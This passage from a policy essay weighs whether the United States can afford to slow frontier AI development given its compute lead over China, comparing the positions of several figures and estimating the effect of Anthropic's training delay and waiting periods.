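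It would be worse if controls failed. The table applies the square-root rule to Parrack's nine-to-one ratio and to the central and lowest figures implied by ChinaTalk's estimates of Chinese compute, assuming that individual companies' advantage shrinks in proportion. The last column shows how long the United States would need to catch up at full speed if it had let China get three months ahead.

| National advantage in compute | Advantage of one American company | American research speed, with China's as 1 | Time to make up three months |
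| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 1.9 | About 3 months |
| 6 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 1.5 | About 6 months |
| 3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.1 | About 3 years |

At nine to one, the United States could pace itself without knowing exactly how far ahead it was, because a mistake would be easy to correct, whereas at three to one a mistake would be nearly impossible to correct in time. The times are also optimistic, because a country with worse AI would have worse AI researchers and would not get the full benefit of its compute. Parrack could instead cite the larger number of AI workers, but that advantage would also shrink if controls failed.

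The compute argument is a fairly strong case for a modest slowdown while controls hold. It is much weaker for the many-year slowdown the AI Futures Project wants, since China would have time to build its own supply of chips.

### Where the positions part

The table shows each position in the terms of the test. Some entries are inferences, because only Parrack and the AI Futures Project set out to do this kind of analysis.

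| | Lead (*L*) | Ground given up by slowing (*c*) | Required margin (*M*) | Delay safety needs (*T*) | Can the US slow down? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump, September | Ahead, no figure | Too much | The whole lead | Little or none | No |
| Johnson | Ahead, no figure | A moratorium would cost the edge | Some lead | Some safety measures | Not by a moratorium |
| Amodei | Limited, but controls can extend it | Small with coordination and controls | About zero | A year or two | Yes, up to the size of the lead |
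| Parrack | Several years of compute | Little or none | Enough to keep the advantage | Not estimated | Yes, alone |
| AI Futures Project | Far less than *T* | Very large without a deal | About zero | Many years | Briefly alone, for long only with China |

Parrack differs from the others mainly over *L*, because he measures it in compute. Trump's September position stands out for its *M*. The AI Futures Project and Amodei mostly disagree about *T*, and better intelligence about China would not settle that disagreement.

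Participants in the debate rarely discuss *e*, the error in the estimated lead, although it could decide whether the lead is large enough to slow down. If the lead is six months and the error is three months, Amodei's rule would allow half as much slowing as he suggests. Parrack comes closest to discussing this error when he warns that China could steal much of the lead overnight.

Bauschard doubts that a larger lead always makes the United States safer, so his objection doesn't fit the table. He cites a warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AI as capable as humans, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late. In that case, extending *L* to make room for a slowdown could provoke the conflict the lead was supposed to prevent.

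### A parallel among companies

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because the company's promise to delay depends on its having a significant lead. The condition is reasonable, because a careful developer that stops alone may leave careless ones to build the technology. But it also lets competitors' progress cancel the delay when the danger is unchanged. In his November essay, Amodei added that he wants to stay ahead because Anthropic can do more to move other companies towards safer practices when it leads them. He acknowledged that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and he did not make that promise depend on what competitors do.

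### What was slowed by December 2026

Anthropic slowed down a little. It delayed one run of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks, but continued its other research. It also committed to try waiting 14 days before using a significantly better model to help build the next one. Amodei presented these steps as a demonstration of the rules he wanted for everyone. Outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and the White House had encouraged other companies to accept them, but evaluators slow development only if someone acts on what they find.

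The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how much difference these measures would make. Each figure is the middle of a wide range.

| Measure | Status | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day waiting period, if kept up throughout | Anthropic will try it | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Proposed for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

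It estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and called this a slight underestimate.

These delays are small compared with a six-month lead. Even four weeks is about 15% of it, and the national lead would shrink by less because only one company made the commitment. Amodei's rule would have allowed far longer delays, as would a more cautious rule that halved the lead to account for error.

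If American companies observed the longer waiting period and Chinese companies did not, a two-month delay would leave the United States at least one month ahead even if its lead was only three months, but a five-month delay could leave it two months behind. By early December, Congress had not passed a law that would force a choice.

The unplanned setbacks that Parrack counts had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, longer than pacing had yet delayed any American company.
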